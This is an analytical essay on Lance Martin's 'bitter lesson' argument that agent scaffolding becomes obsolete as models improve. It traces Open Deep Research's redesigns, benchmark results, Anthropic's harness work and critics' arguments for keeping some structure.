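# "Learning the Bitter Lesson": Lance Martin on agent scaffolding made obsolete by better models

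## The essay's claim and the project behind it

"Learning the Bitter Lesson" is a short essay about software engineering that Lance Martin published on 30 July 2025. Martin was then a machine learning engineer at LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications with large language models. He had earlier worked on self-driving cars at Uber, as he said that autumn in a High Signal podcast interview, *From Context Engineering to AI Agent Harnesses*.

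The essay is about the code that developers write around a model. Some of this code exists only because the model is bad at something. For instance, if a model plans long tasks poorly, a developer can set the steps in advance and have the model do them one at a time. Martin calls the assumptions behind such code "structure". He argues that structure which helps a weak model holds back a strong one, so an application gains little from a better model while its code still relies on the old assumptions. He concludes that developers should expect to remove structure and should make it easy to remove.

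Martin's evidence is Open Deep Research, a free program that takes a question, searches the web and writes a report. He told High Signal that he had to rebuild it three or four times as models improved. The essay describes three of the designs.

### Sutton's lesson and Chung's rule

The title comes from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and argued that general methods that exploit computation end up well ahead of methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He explained that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were constant. If it were, writing down what experts know would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project,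 far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it performs better.

Sutton found the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into the program, which helps in the short term and satisfies them. Then the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge starts to hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who take the opposite approach and scale up search or learning.

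Martin illustrates this with computer vision. For decades, researchers hand-designed the features that programs extracted from images. One method, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), records how strongly edges run in each direction within small patches of an image. Another, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), picks out distinctive points and describes their surroundings in a way that changes little when the image is rotated or resized. Both rely on their designers' judgment of what matters in an image, so a program that uses them is limited to the patterns the designers anticipated. As data and computation grew, deep networks that learned features directly from pixels outperformed these methods.

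The line between general methods and built-in knowledge has moved since Sutton wrote his essay. In 2019 he named convolution, which slides one small filter across a whole image, as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks still kept. When Martin retold the story on High Signal six years later, he used convolutional networks as his example of built-in structure that lost, because transformers, a more general architecture, had since overtaken them.

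For developers who have to ship a product in the meantime, Martin draws on a talk by Hyung Won Chung, whom he identifies with OpenAI. Chung's rule, as Martin quotes it, is to add the structure that the current level of compute and data requires, then remove it later because the same shortcuts will block further improvement. This is milder than some versions of Sutton's argument. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is enough, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Chung's rule requires only the soft reading. Under his rule, an approach that later loses may still have been the right choice at the time.

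Martin replaces computation with the model in Sutton's argument. Developers who rent a language model from a provider see a new and better model every few months, rather than the growth in computation itself. This substitution turns a remark about research strategy into advice about applications, though it is not obvious that Sutton's argument still holds after it.

### Workflows and agents

A language model on its own only produces text. With tool calling, the developer gives the model a description of a tool, such as a web search that takes a query as its only parameter, and the model can reply with a structured request that fills in the query. Separate software called the harness, which many developers call scaffolding, executes the request, adds the result as a message to a growing list, and sends the list back to the model for its next turn.

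Martin follows the definitions of workflows and agents that Anthropic published in late 2024. In a workflow, the developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, and any step may include a model call. In an agent, the model chooses which tools to call, and in what order, until the task is done. In the High Signal interview, Martin's example of a job for a workflow is running the same five tests on every proposed change to a program. His standard example for an agent is research, where each search depends on what the last one found.

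By his own later criterion, then, a research assistant should be an agent. He first built it as a workflow.

### Three designs for one research assistant

Martin had tried agents in 2023 and found them frustrating. Models did not call tools reliably, and their context windows, the amount of text they could process at once, were small. He told High Signal that agents also often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, which wasted money and meant someone had to watch them. He designed the version he released in late 2024 to avoid this. One model call turned the user's request into a list of report sections. A set of workers then researched and wrote all the sections at the same time, and the program joined the results.

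He names three assumptions in this design: a request should be broken into report sections, the workers should write those sections in parallel for speed, and the system should avoid tool calling to stay reliable. Avoiding tool calling was sensible given the models of 2024.

These assumptions tightly constrained the model. LangChain's *open deep research* (2025), the project's repository as of June 2025, contains the code for a later form of the workflow, in which models can't depart from the programmed steps. A planning model reads initial search results and drafts a list of sections, and the program waits for the user to approve the list or ask for changes. Each section that needs research then has its own branch, where a model writes search queries (two by default) and the program runs them. A model writes the section from the results, and another call grades it pass or fail. By default,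 a section that fails gets one more round of searching and is then accepted regardless of its grade.

The reasons for this caution weakened within months. Tool calling was improving at the end of 2024, and in early 2025 developers were adopting the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting tools and data sources to any application that supports it. An agent could use whatever people made available through MCP, but Martin's workflow could not because it never let a model choose a tool. The workflow also split every request into sections, even when that didn't suit the question, and its reports were sometimes disjointed.

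LangChain's code shows why the reports were disjointed. The instructions for writing a section contain the report's topic and the section's name, description, and search results, but nothing from the other sections. Only the calls that write the introduction and conclusion include the finished body, and the last step joins the pieces in their planned order without editing them.

Martin's second design was a multi-agent system, in which one agent starts others, called subagents, and gives each a part of the task. This version used tool calling, so the system could plan its research more freely, but each subagent still wrote its own section of the report. In the June 2025 code, a supervising agent calls a tool that lists the sections, and the program starts one researcher subagent per section. Each researcher receives only the entry for its own section. The researchers work in parallel and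 return finished prose.

The reports were still disjointed. Martin connects this with a point made by Walden Yan, of the AI company Cognition, that multi-agent systems are hard to get right because the subagents often communicate poorly with one another. Two subagents writing neighbouring sections can repeat or contradict each other without being able to tell. Martin also knew the opposing view. The notes to Latent Space's *Context Engineering for Agents*, another 2025 podcast interview with him, link to both Cognition's post against building such systems and Anthropic's account of the multi-agent researcher it had built.

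He blames himself for the second failure. Chung had warned that people who update their methods often fail to remove all of the old structure, and Martin did this when he replaced the workflow with agents but kept the parallel writing.

In the third design, subagents still gather material in parallel, under a plan that the system can adapt to the question, but a single final step now writes the report from everything they collect. This partly answers Yan's objection, because subagents that read different sources need less coordination than subagents that write adjoining pages. Subagents also keep the volume of text under control, because each can do the heavy reading in its own context window and return only what it found. Martin told High Signal that he had once given a research agent search tools and let it run, and that the accumulated results came to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the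 word fragments in which providers measure text), which was slow and expensive.

### The benchmark score, then and now

The final design scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, which put it in the top ten at the time. Martin calls this "not bad for a small open source effort".

The test, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), consists of 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, written by specialists across 22 fields. For each task, a judge model sets criteria under four headings (comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability) and scores the report against a reference report. The judge is about as dependable as a person. On pairs of reports from the Chinese tasks, it agreed with human experts 71% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68% of the time.

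In the first published results, Google's research agent scored 48.88, OpenAI's 46.98 and Perplexity's 42.25, so Martin's 43.5 falls among the commercial products. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 40.67 with an ordinary web search tool. If the scores are comparable, Open Deep Research did only about three points better than that model with search. They may not be, because the benchmark's judge was updated in mid-July 2025 and Martin does not name the model behind his score.

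By April 2026 the top entry in the *DeepResearch Bench* announcements had reached 57.00, and an open-source agent had reached 53.52. The benchmark used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, but Google had announced that it would retire the model in June 2026. In May the maintainers switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and opened a separate leaderboard for the new judge's scores, according to the *DeepResearch Bench* README. Scores on the two leaderboards are not comparable. An Infosys agent scored about 51 on the new one in a snapshot of 14 September 2026, reproduced in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), but that score doesn't show whether the agent is better or worse than one that scored 51 the year before.

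Open Deep Research's score also rose. In a leaderboard table that the software company Onyx reproduced in early 2026, still under the old judge, a version running on GPT-5 with a search service called Gensee ranks eighth at 50.60, seven points above the score in the essay. This gain doesn't clearly confirm Martin's thesis, because the entry's label shows that the search service changed as well as the model.

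### What the case can and cannot support

Martin's story shows convincingly how an assumption can block an improvement, and readers can check the mechanism in the code. A program that never lets the model choose a tool cannot benefit when models get better at choosing tools. The evidence for how much this mattered is thin, since it comes from one project, described by the person who built it. He gives a score for the last design but not for the two before it.

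The thesis also implies that the workflow should beat the agent on a model from 2024 but lose to it on a model from mid-2025, which is a more specific prediction than that the newest version will be the best. Testing this takes four measurements, one for each design on each model. The essay gives only one score, from July 2025. Both the models and the design had changed since late 2024, so we can't tell from that score how much each contributed.

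LangChain had the means to do better. The June 2025 repository includes a test script that has the workflow and the second, multi-agent design write reports and then compares their quality. A developer can run both on the same model; the README shows how to do it with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which also serves as the grader. That would supply two of the four measurements. But the script sends its results to LangSmith, LangChain's logging service, and LangChain published no figures from it in the repository. (Controlled comparisons of other harnesses came later, in 2026.)

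As late as June 2025, LangChain's README described the workflow as ideal where a report's quality and accuracy were critical, and offered the multi-agent version for speed. This fits poorly with the essay, because tool calling had been improving for half a year by then, and the people who maintained both versions still did not think the more agentic one produced better reports. They may have recommended the workflow partly because it paused for human approval, which gave users more control over the plan. The recommendation may also just confirm that the multi-agent design was flawed.

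Parallel writing, the fault that took Martin longest to fix, fits his thesis less well than his other two original assumptions. Avoiding tools and imposing a fixed breakdown of the task both made up for weaknesses that models then outgrew. He chose parallel writing to make the program fast, and it produced disjointed reports with both the 2024 and the 2025 models. Nothing in his account suggests that better models turned a good decision into a bad one. Model progress may have helped fix the problem, since a larger context window makes it easier to write a whole report in one go. Still, much of the improvement he describes between the second and third designs seems to come from correcting an ordinary design mistake, which a careful developer might have fixed a year earlier.

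The third design also imposes structure. It requires research to come before writing and assumes that one pass over the collected material is enough. Human researchers often discover a gap while drafting and go back to do more research. A model that could work this way would be prevented from doing so, because writing is the program's last step.

Yuhong Sun of Onyx, a competitor whose research agent led the benchmark in early 2026, thinks one part of Open Deep Research has outlived its use, the step in which a model summarises web results before the research agent sees them. In *Onyx takes first place in DeepResearch Bench*, Sun (2026) argues that this step helps weaker models by cutting out noise but handicaps better ones. The model writing the summary does not know what the other results contain, so it may discard a new finding and keep one the agent already has. Facts also get separated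 from their sources, which makes contradictions harder to resolve. Sun's objection, made within seven months of the essay, applies Martin's argument to Martin's own program. Sun does not measure how much the summaries hurt performance, and he was promoting a rival product. His system, which scored 54.92, also has plenty of structure: it plans in a separate stage before any research starts, and the agent directing the research can only send out another researcher or call for the final report.

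## Martin's design advice, from 2025 to 2026

Developers notice a missing workaround much sooner than an obsolete one, which is a strong reason to look for structure to remove. If a program lacks a workaround that its model needs, it fails in front of users and someone fixes it. An obsolete workaround is harder to notice because the program still works as well as it did before. The only symptom is that the program doesn't improve when the model does, and meanwhile the old code still costs money to run and maintain.

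Some of the people who argue for removal have lost work this way. Yichao "Peak" Ji, chief scientist of the agent company Manus, spent years at an earlier startup training his own models to extract information from text. In a July 2025 post for Manus, he recalls that GPT-3 and Flan-T5 made those models irrelevant overnight. Martin gave High Signal a smaller example. Two years earlier, developers were fine-tuning models (training them further on their own examples) to produce output in a fixed format. The big providers' standard models now do this well without fine-tuning.

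### The three lessons

The essay ends with three lessons: understand the structure in your application, re-evaluate it as models improve, and make it easy to remove.

The first lesson is to find the assumptions a design makes about the model. This is hard because code rarely shows why a step exists. For example, a step may split a task into parts because the parts are separate or because the model used to lose track of long tasks, and only the second reason can become outdated as models improve.

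Martin adds advice from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, to "build things that don't quite work" yet, since models will catch up, often quickly. Martin's example on High Signal was Cursor, a code editor built around AI, which in his view did not work well until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cursor is a favourable example, since a company that bet on an ability that arrived two years late would probably not have survived to be cited.

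Kaplan's advice also sometimes conflicts with Chung's rule, because following it can mean leaving out structure that today's model needs and waiting for a better model. Martin endorses both without saying how to choose between them. The choice presumably depends on how soon the better model will arrive and whether the product can survive until then.

On the second lesson, Martin admits he was slow to re-examine his assumptions as tool calling improved. By autumn he was telling High Signal's listeners to expect an application's assumptions to be wrong within about six months. He also thought rebuilding had become much less painful because coding models could do a lot of the work.

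The third lesson affects the choice of tools. LangGraph, LangChain's framework, lets a developer describe a program as a graph, in which each node is a step and the edges determine which step runs next. It also supplies general services such as checkpointing, which saves a program's state so that it can resume later. Martin used these low-level parts but avoided "agent abstractions", ready-made components that package an agent's behaviour for the developer. These components put some of the assumptions inside someone else's library, where the developer may not see them and can't easily delete them, whereas a node in a graph is easy to find and remove. Martin credits this concern about abstractions to Walden Yan of Cognition and Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive.

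He soon returned to ready-made harnesses. In Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents* (January 2026), he described working extensively on Deep Agents, a general-purpose harness from LangChain. It has only a few simple tools, such as ones for reading, writing and searching files, so it makes fewer assumptions about the task than a packaged research agent would.

On High Signal, Martin recommended trying a good prompt first, then a workflow, and building an agent only if the problem is too open-ended for fixed steps. The next step is to use several cooperating agents, and the last is to train a model.

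### A test with weaker and stronger models

A developer can follow all three lessons and still not know whether a harness is limiting the model's performance. Martin took a test for this from Ji, whom he interviewed in an October 2025 webinar. A viewer published the webinar as *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*.

Ji said his team keeps the agent's architecture fixed and switches the model. If the product improves a lot with a stronger model, the architecture is more likely to last, because next year's weak model may be as good as this year's strong one. Manus does this every month or two, using open-source models and sometimes early access to unreleased ones. Martin's version, on High Signal, uses a weak, a middling and a state-of-the-art model. If scores don't rise with each stronger model, the developer should suspect the harness.

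Suppose a team has two harnesses for the same job and scores both out of 100. These numbers are invented:

| Harness | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 52 | 58 | 59 |
| Agent with general tools | 31 | 54 | 73 |

A team that can only afford the middling model should ship the workflow today, because it scores four points higher than the agent. Switching to the strong model adds one point to the workflow's score and nineteen to the agent's, so a team that still uses the workflow once the strong model becomes cheap will be fourteen points behind.

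The agent's 73 in the second row shows that the test has harder questions left and that the strong model is better at this job. Without that score, either a lack of harder questions or a strong model that is no better could explain why the first row rises only from 58 to 59. Martin describes the test for a single system, but a flat line is hard to interpret without a less restrictive harness to compare it with.

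A harness can still limit a model even if scores rise when a better model is swapped in. Martin's first research assistant never let the model choose a tool, yet its scores would probably have risen with a better model because better models write better prose. The test also can't detect a limit on an ability that no current model has.

### Manus, Claude Code and other rebuilds

Martin's main example of constant rebuilding is Manus, which redesigned its agent five times between its launch in March 2025 and the October webinar. He attributes the redesigns to improving models, and Ji partly agrees. Ji said the product's biggest gains had all come from removing tricks and trusting the model a little more.

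The details from Manus give Martin's explanation only mixed support. Early versions kept a plan in a to-do file, and in some tasks about a third of the agent's actions went into updating it. Manus replaced the file with a separate agent that manages the plan, which removed a lot of waste but swapped one piece of structure for another. tianpan.co's *Six Context Engineering Techniques That Make Manus Work in Production* (2026) rejects Martin's explanation. It says the team rebuilt Manus (four times, by its count) because it had discovered better ways to fill the context window, "not because of model changes". Ji's own account is the better authority, and he did name the models as a reason, though he added that they change in behaviour as well as improve. The five rebuilds show that agent code doesn't last long, but they are weaker evidence of how often a better model was the cause.

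The other example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Martin told High Signal that Boris Cherny, who leads it, had once attributed 70% of the product's success to the model and 30% to the harness. He said Cherny had also agreed, when asked, that better models would make the harness work irrelevant. Martin was recalling a question-and-answer session, and the percentages are an impression rather than a measurement.

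Cherny has since said similar things himself on a Y Combinator podcast. *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on the episode, reports that his team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. According to Cherny, developers constantly choose between engineering work that might extend a model's ability by 10–20% and waiting for the next model. In a transcript at versolexis.pages.dev, he says that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier. He attributes this at least partly to trying features on users and learning from them, so better models don't account for all of the turnover.

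Other developers reached similar conclusions. The second part of *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (December 2025) draws directly on Ji and Martin. Atharva Raykar gave nearly the same advice that October in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, without citing Martin. He contrasts "artisanal" designs, which prescribe how a model should work, with "bitter-lessoned" ones, which give it a goal, some tools and feedback. He accepts artisanal parts where a model isn't yet good enough, if developers make them especially easy to remove.

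Raykar also has some evidence from coding tools rather than research agents. The first AI coding tools cut a codebase into chunks, indexed them, and gave the model the chunks that looked relevant. Newer ones, including Claude Code, let the model run its own searches. When OpenAI released GPT-5 Codex, it cut the standing instructions in its Codex command-line tool from about 300 lines to about 100.

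Shorter instructions may mean that the model has become more capable in general, or that its maker has trained it to work in that particular harness. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (timkellogg.me, 2025) suggests the second explanation, describing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as behaving as if Anthropic had trained Claude Code into it. In that case, the model has learned the harness's structure, and a developer with a different harness may find that the new model fits worse than the old one did.

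This seems to have happened to Cognition, which had to rework its coding agent, Devin, for Sonnet 4.5. Cognition reported that the new version was twice as fast and scored 12% better on the company's own tests, and it kept the old Devin available for users who preferred it. Raykar notes that Devin moved from one artisanal design to another because the model had improved, but not enough to work without one.

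### Context anxiety

The example Martin has used most since joining Anthropic also involves Sonnet 4.5. The model tracked how much of its context window it had used and began to rush its work as it approached what it estimated to be the limit. fischerafael reports in *The model that learned to worry* that Cognition saw it take shortcuts and finish tasks early, and that it consistently underestimated how much room it had left. Developers called this "context anxiety".

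Anthropic ran into this problem while building a harness for coding tasks that last for hours. Prithvi Rajasekaran describes the remedy in the company's post on harness design. Compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, was not enough, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still show the same anxiety. So the team added context resets, in which the harness cleared the entire context window and started a new agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. The resets worked but made the harness more complicated and every run slower and more expensive.

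Rajasekaran then found that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, so he dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with ordinary compaction. Martin puts this a little more strongly in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, published on 2 April 2026, where he writes that the behaviour "was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight".

This is a strong example of why old workarounds should be checked against new models. A team added a component for a specific reason, the reason disappeared within one model generation, and the component kept adding delay and expense until someone checked. The example fits the bitter lesson less well, because context anxiety was a quirk of a particular model rather than a long-standing weakness that growing computation gradually overcame. That is closer to Ji's remark that models change as well as improve. Martin also warns that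 unneeded components can limit a model's performance, but he gives no scores for Opus 4.5 with and without the resets, so he establishes only that they added delay, expense and complexity.

Rajasekaran's later work shows how to remove components from a harness. He first cut his harness back drastically, but he could not match its earlier performance or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. So he then removed one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, he could drop the rule that divided the work into short sprints, and the model still built software coherently for over two hours. He kept the planning agent because the model attempted less ambitious applications without it.

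### The BrowseComp results

In his April post, Martin reduces the advice to one question for developers to ask about a harness: "what can I stop doing?" He supports this with scores on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web.

One comparison concerns how harnesses handle tool results. They commonly put the whole result into the model's context window, so a model that needs one column of a large table has to read every column. A developer could build a filter into the tool, but would then have to decide in advance what matters. Anthropic instead let Opus 4.6 write and run short programs that called the tools, filtered the results, and returned only the part the model needed. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

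This is the best number in Martin's case, because the model stayed the same and only the harness changed. But he gives no corresponding scores for an older model, so half of his thesis, that the old harness once helped, remains untested. It may have been a poor choice all along, as parallel writing was in Open Deep Research.

The other comparison keeps the harness constant and changes the model, much as Ji does. With compaction, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever budget Anthropic gave it. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. This harness easily meets Ji's standard. Martin takes the results as a sign that Claude has become better at choosing what to remember, which is probably part of the explanation. But Opus models are larger and more expensive than Sonnet models, and newer models are also better at searching, so the scores don't measure the quality of the summaries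 alone.

One of the post's examples is Claude playing Pokémon with a folder for its own notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town, and two of its 31 files recorded almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three gym badges, ten files arranged in directories, and a list of lessons from its own failures.

### What models may absorb

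In a January 2026 post on agent design, Martin noted that developers still wrote rules by hand for when an agent should summarise its history, move material out of its context window, or start a subagent. He cited the bitter lesson and suggested that models might learn to make many of these decisions themselves. His main evidence was research on recursive language models, which keep a long text outside the context window and inspect it by writing code and calling models on parts of it. Researchers can train a model to do this well, so that it needs fewer rules from a developer.

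He was more specific in the Chroma interview that month. He expected models to learn when to delegate to a subagent and when to move old tool results into files. Jeff Huber of Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, proposed a way to predict which scaffolding would become obsolete next. He said that if someone could train a classifier to make a decision correctly across many fields, AI companies could train their models to make it too. Martin agreed, but he thought personal memory would be harder, because what is worth remembering depends on the user. A user's allergy matters in every conversation, unlike a passing enthusiasm for Greek food. He thought models might learn how to store and find memories, but he expected users to keep giving their own instructions about what to remember.

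By mid-2026 he was arguing that developers should leave the organisation of memory to the model as well. At the AI Engineer World's Fair, a listener asked why agents tended to store memories in files rather than databases. According to AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), Martin replied that either would work, as long as the model could arrange the contents freely. He said, without giving figures, that in his experience performance dropped when developers specified in advance which types of memory to save.

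In the same talk, Martin gave an example of how free-form memory can go wrong. In one Pokémon experiment, Claude recorded a location incorrectly, relied on the note later, and fell through the same trapdoor in all five runs. Martin fixed this by adding a process he calls dreaming, which reviews past sessions and corrects the notes between runs. The model still decides what the notes contain, but dreaming adds to the harness because the model makes mistakes it doesn't catch while playing.

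### Managed Agents

If nobody can predict which parts of a harness the next model will make unnecessary, a developer can at least make the whole harness replaceable. Anthropic used this idea to design Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks on the company's servers. Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen explain the design in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

The service separates an agent into three parts. The session is a log of everything that has happened, which the system can add to but never deletes from. The harness is the loop that calls Claude and passes on its tool requests. The sandbox is an isolated environment where Claude runs code and edits files. The parts communicate through a few fixed commands, so Anthropic can rewrite one without affecting the others. The post compares this to an operating system, in which a program uses the same command to read from a 1970s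 disk pack or a modern solid-state drive.

In the first version, all three parts shared one container, a self-contained environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. The harness was also built on the assumption that everything Claude worked on was in that container, which caused trouble when customers wanted to connect Claude to their own private networks. Anthropic had chosen one container partly because earlier models could not manage several environments at once, which was another assumption about the model that stopped being true.

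The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, Claude receives an error message and can ask for a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, another copy reads the session log and continues from the last event. The log also makes compaction less risky, since a harness can retrieve details that a summary left out. The separation also cut the median delay before the first word of a response by about 60%, because a session no longer waits for a container it may not need.

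This is the essay's third lesson on a larger scale, with one important change. In 2025 Martin wanted all structure to be easy to remove. The Managed Agents post makes a deliberate exception for the interfaces, which Anthropic means to outlast any particular harness. They are assumptions too: that an agent will need a durable record, for example, and a place to run code. Those are much safer bets than a fixed list of report sections, but a service launched in April 2026 has not had time to show that they will last. (Martin would also keep some boundaries for security, cost and user experience.)

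With a hosted harness, the vendor also takes over much of the work of removing old structure. The trend began earlier, in September 2025, when Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced built-in tools for clearing old material from the context window and storing memories, which developers had been building themselves. In *Prompts to Pipelines v3*, MacDonald says that harnesses began to include the coordination code that serious teams had written by hand in the summer of 2026. That structure disappeared from those teams' own code, but some of it now runs in the vendor's harness.

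Martin's employers have had a stake in his advice throughout. He recommended LangGraph's low-level parts while working for the company that makes it, and advised developers to rely more on Claude and less on their own code while working for Anthropic. Anthropic sells Claude and, with Managed Agents, a harness to run it in. The BrowseComp figures are Anthropic's results for its own models. Not all of the advice favours Anthropic, though, since it charges by the token and an agent that filters its own tool results reads fewer tokens.

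## Arguments for keeping some structure

Martin himself makes two of the better arguments for structure. Most of the others come from people discussing Sutton's essay rather than Martin's.

### What carries over from Sutton

Sutton was advising people who design learning methods. He favoured search and learning because both keep improving as a program gets more computation. A developer who rents a language model, by contrast, gets one that someone else has already trained, and it stays the same until the provider changes it. Deleting a planning step from a research assistant leaves more decisions to that model but doesn't make the assistant learn anything.

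The observation that fixed assumptions become outdated still applies, whether models improve through more computation, better data or anything else.

The analogy is quite close when it comes to limits on computation. Omar Khattab (2025), in *Engineering AI Systems That Endure the Bitter Lesson*, reads Sutton's "search" as roughly what developers now call inference-time scaling, or using more computation while solving a problem. An agent can do this by taking more turns. LangChain's workflow of June 2025 stopped by default after one extra round of searching, however hard the question was, so it limited computation in something like Sutton's sense.

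But developers can't use the analogy to predict which part of a harness will become obsolete, or when. Sutton could extrapolate his trend because the price of computation fell steadily. A developer depends on what a provider decides to train, and a new model may be much better at one thing and no better at another. When Rajasekaran moved his coding harness to Opus 4.6, he could drop the short sprints but not the planning agent, a difference nobody could have predicted from the bitter lesson.

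Sutton's and Martin's arguments also differ in timescale. In an August 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter argued that Sutton's lesson is about how to spend a whole career, not how to compare methods at a particular moment. Another objected that the word "ultimately" makes the claim hard to test, since nobody can say how much time must pass before a question is settled. Martin's version has the same weakness, because if a workaround is still useful after three generations of models, a believer can say that later models will make it obsolete. His estimate that assumptions go wrong within about six months is easier to check, though it is a rule of thumb.

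Sutton is unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. That prediction helps little in choosing between a workflow and an agent, but it makes Sutton a weaker source to cite for the advice to trust the model.

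### Goals, data and the cost of computation

Drew Breunig, who writes about building with AI, points out in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) that all of Sutton's examples come from fields where success is easy to measure. Chess programs can be judged by whether they win, and speech recognisers by comparing their output with a transcript. Breunig published the piece two days after Martin's essay, but he was responding to the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had suggested that if companies can train agents on outputs alone, a company that can define quality and supply enough examples may not need to understand its own processes.

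Breunig doubts that most companies can define quality well or record the interactions that produce their output. Those he has dealt with struggle to state their objectives clearly, and people game whatever metrics they settle on. Even with a good definition of quality, a program without a record of those interactions has no data showing what it can change. Rogers similarly contrasts games, where a program can generate as much data as it needs by playing, with language, where people have to write the text.

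Martin isn't asking companies to train anything, so much of the data problem falls on the model's provider. But the measurement problem does affect his advice, because a developer who removes a step has to find out whether the results got worse. For a research report, that is partly a matter of opinion, even among experts.

How easily results can be measured may also affect which structure becomes obsolete first. Martin told High Signal about a rule he credits to the AI researcher Jason Wei, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. If Wei is right, workarounds that help models write code that passes tests should become obsolete sooner than workarounds that help them, say, handle an upset customer tactfully.

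Breunig also objects that computation costs money. OpenAI's o3 got the first breakthrough score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but it reportedly cost about $30,000 per task. His main example of a cheaper approach is Stockfish, a free chess program.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. Until 2020 Stockfish calculated the score with a formula experts had built from chess concepts. Its rival Leela Chess Zero started with only the rules and learned to judge positions by playing an enormous number of games. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could calculate the score instead, though the formula remained the default at first. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so an ordinary processor can update the score quickly. In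 60,000 fast games against the version with the formula, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest.

According to Breunig, this network was hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best one, but Stockfish still overtook Leela because its search was more efficient and went deeper. He calls Stockfish unbeaten since, which is nearly true. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that it beat Leela in the Season 28 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship with 57.5 points out of 100. In another of the championship's events, Leela finished a point ahead of Stockfish.

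Breunig concludes that a small special-purpose model inside conventional software can be better and more practical than a large general one. A commenter on Hacker News replied that Stockfish is not a counterexample to Sutton's lesson, because its search also improves with more computation, and search is one of the two methods Sutton says scale this way.

Stockfish's later history mostly supports the reply. In Stockfish 16.1, the developers removed the handcrafted formula that held the experts' chess knowledge, but kept the search. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions per second. Its developers can train its networks on over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's small network is therefore partly a product of Leela, the large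 learned system that Breunig contrasts it with.

His point about cost still holds. A cheap specialised component can beat a large general one when time and hardware are limited, and most products have a budget. But chess suits specialised components unusually well because its rules never change and nobody disputes the result, conditions that most businesses lack by Breunig's own argument.

### Specifications and other things a model can't know

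Khattab created DSPy, a framework for programming with language models. In his talk, given shortly before Martin's essay came out, he asks what an AI engineer is for if building in knowledge of a field is a mistake. He answers that Sutton was writing about how to maximise intelligence, whereas people write software because they want something reliable. He notes that the world already has eight billion general intelligences and still needs software. He thinks engineers make systems reliable by "subtracting agency and subtracting intelligence in exactly the right places".

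Khattab compares the bitter lesson to programmers' old warning against premature optimisation. His example is code that computes a square root by manipulating the bits of one old machine's number format. On a different machine, it may give wrong answers or run more slowly than the built-in square root. The programmer should have asked for a square root and left the method to the machine. His rule is to write at the highest level of abstraction available and go lower only after showing that the higher level isn't good enough.

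He argues that long prompts break this rule. A typical one mixes the task definition with wording that happened to work on one model and instructions about how to reason and format the output, so someone reading it a year later can't tell which parts are requirements and which are tricks to get the model to work.

Khattab wants three things to stay the same when the model changes. The first is a short description of the task in ordinary language and its inputs and outputs, which DSPy calls a signature. The second is a set of evaluations that record what the developer counts as success. The third is code for whatever is specific to the application, including its tools, its "essential control flow", and rules about where private data may go. He wants models, reasoning strategies, and the methods that tune the system to be easy to swap, so that a developer can, for example, replace a fixed chain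 of reasoning with an agent without redefining the task.

In Open Deep Research, the signature would specify a question as input and a sourced report as output. Writing the report in parallel sections was a strategy, and under Khattab's scheme Martin could have changed it without changing his definition of a good report. Khattab's rule helps a developer separate requirements from workarounds in the code, but the developer still has to decide which control flow is essential, which is the hard part. Martin had good reasons in 2024 to think that his fixed steps were essential. A list of sections is a real requirement for a bank whose reports must follow a set template, but in Martin's program it was a way of managing a weak model.

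He was recommending his own framework, DSPy, and he cites it and ColBERT, a search system he also built, as evidence that some abstractions last. The basic designs of both have survived several generations of models, which shows that they are durable but not that applications built this way work better.

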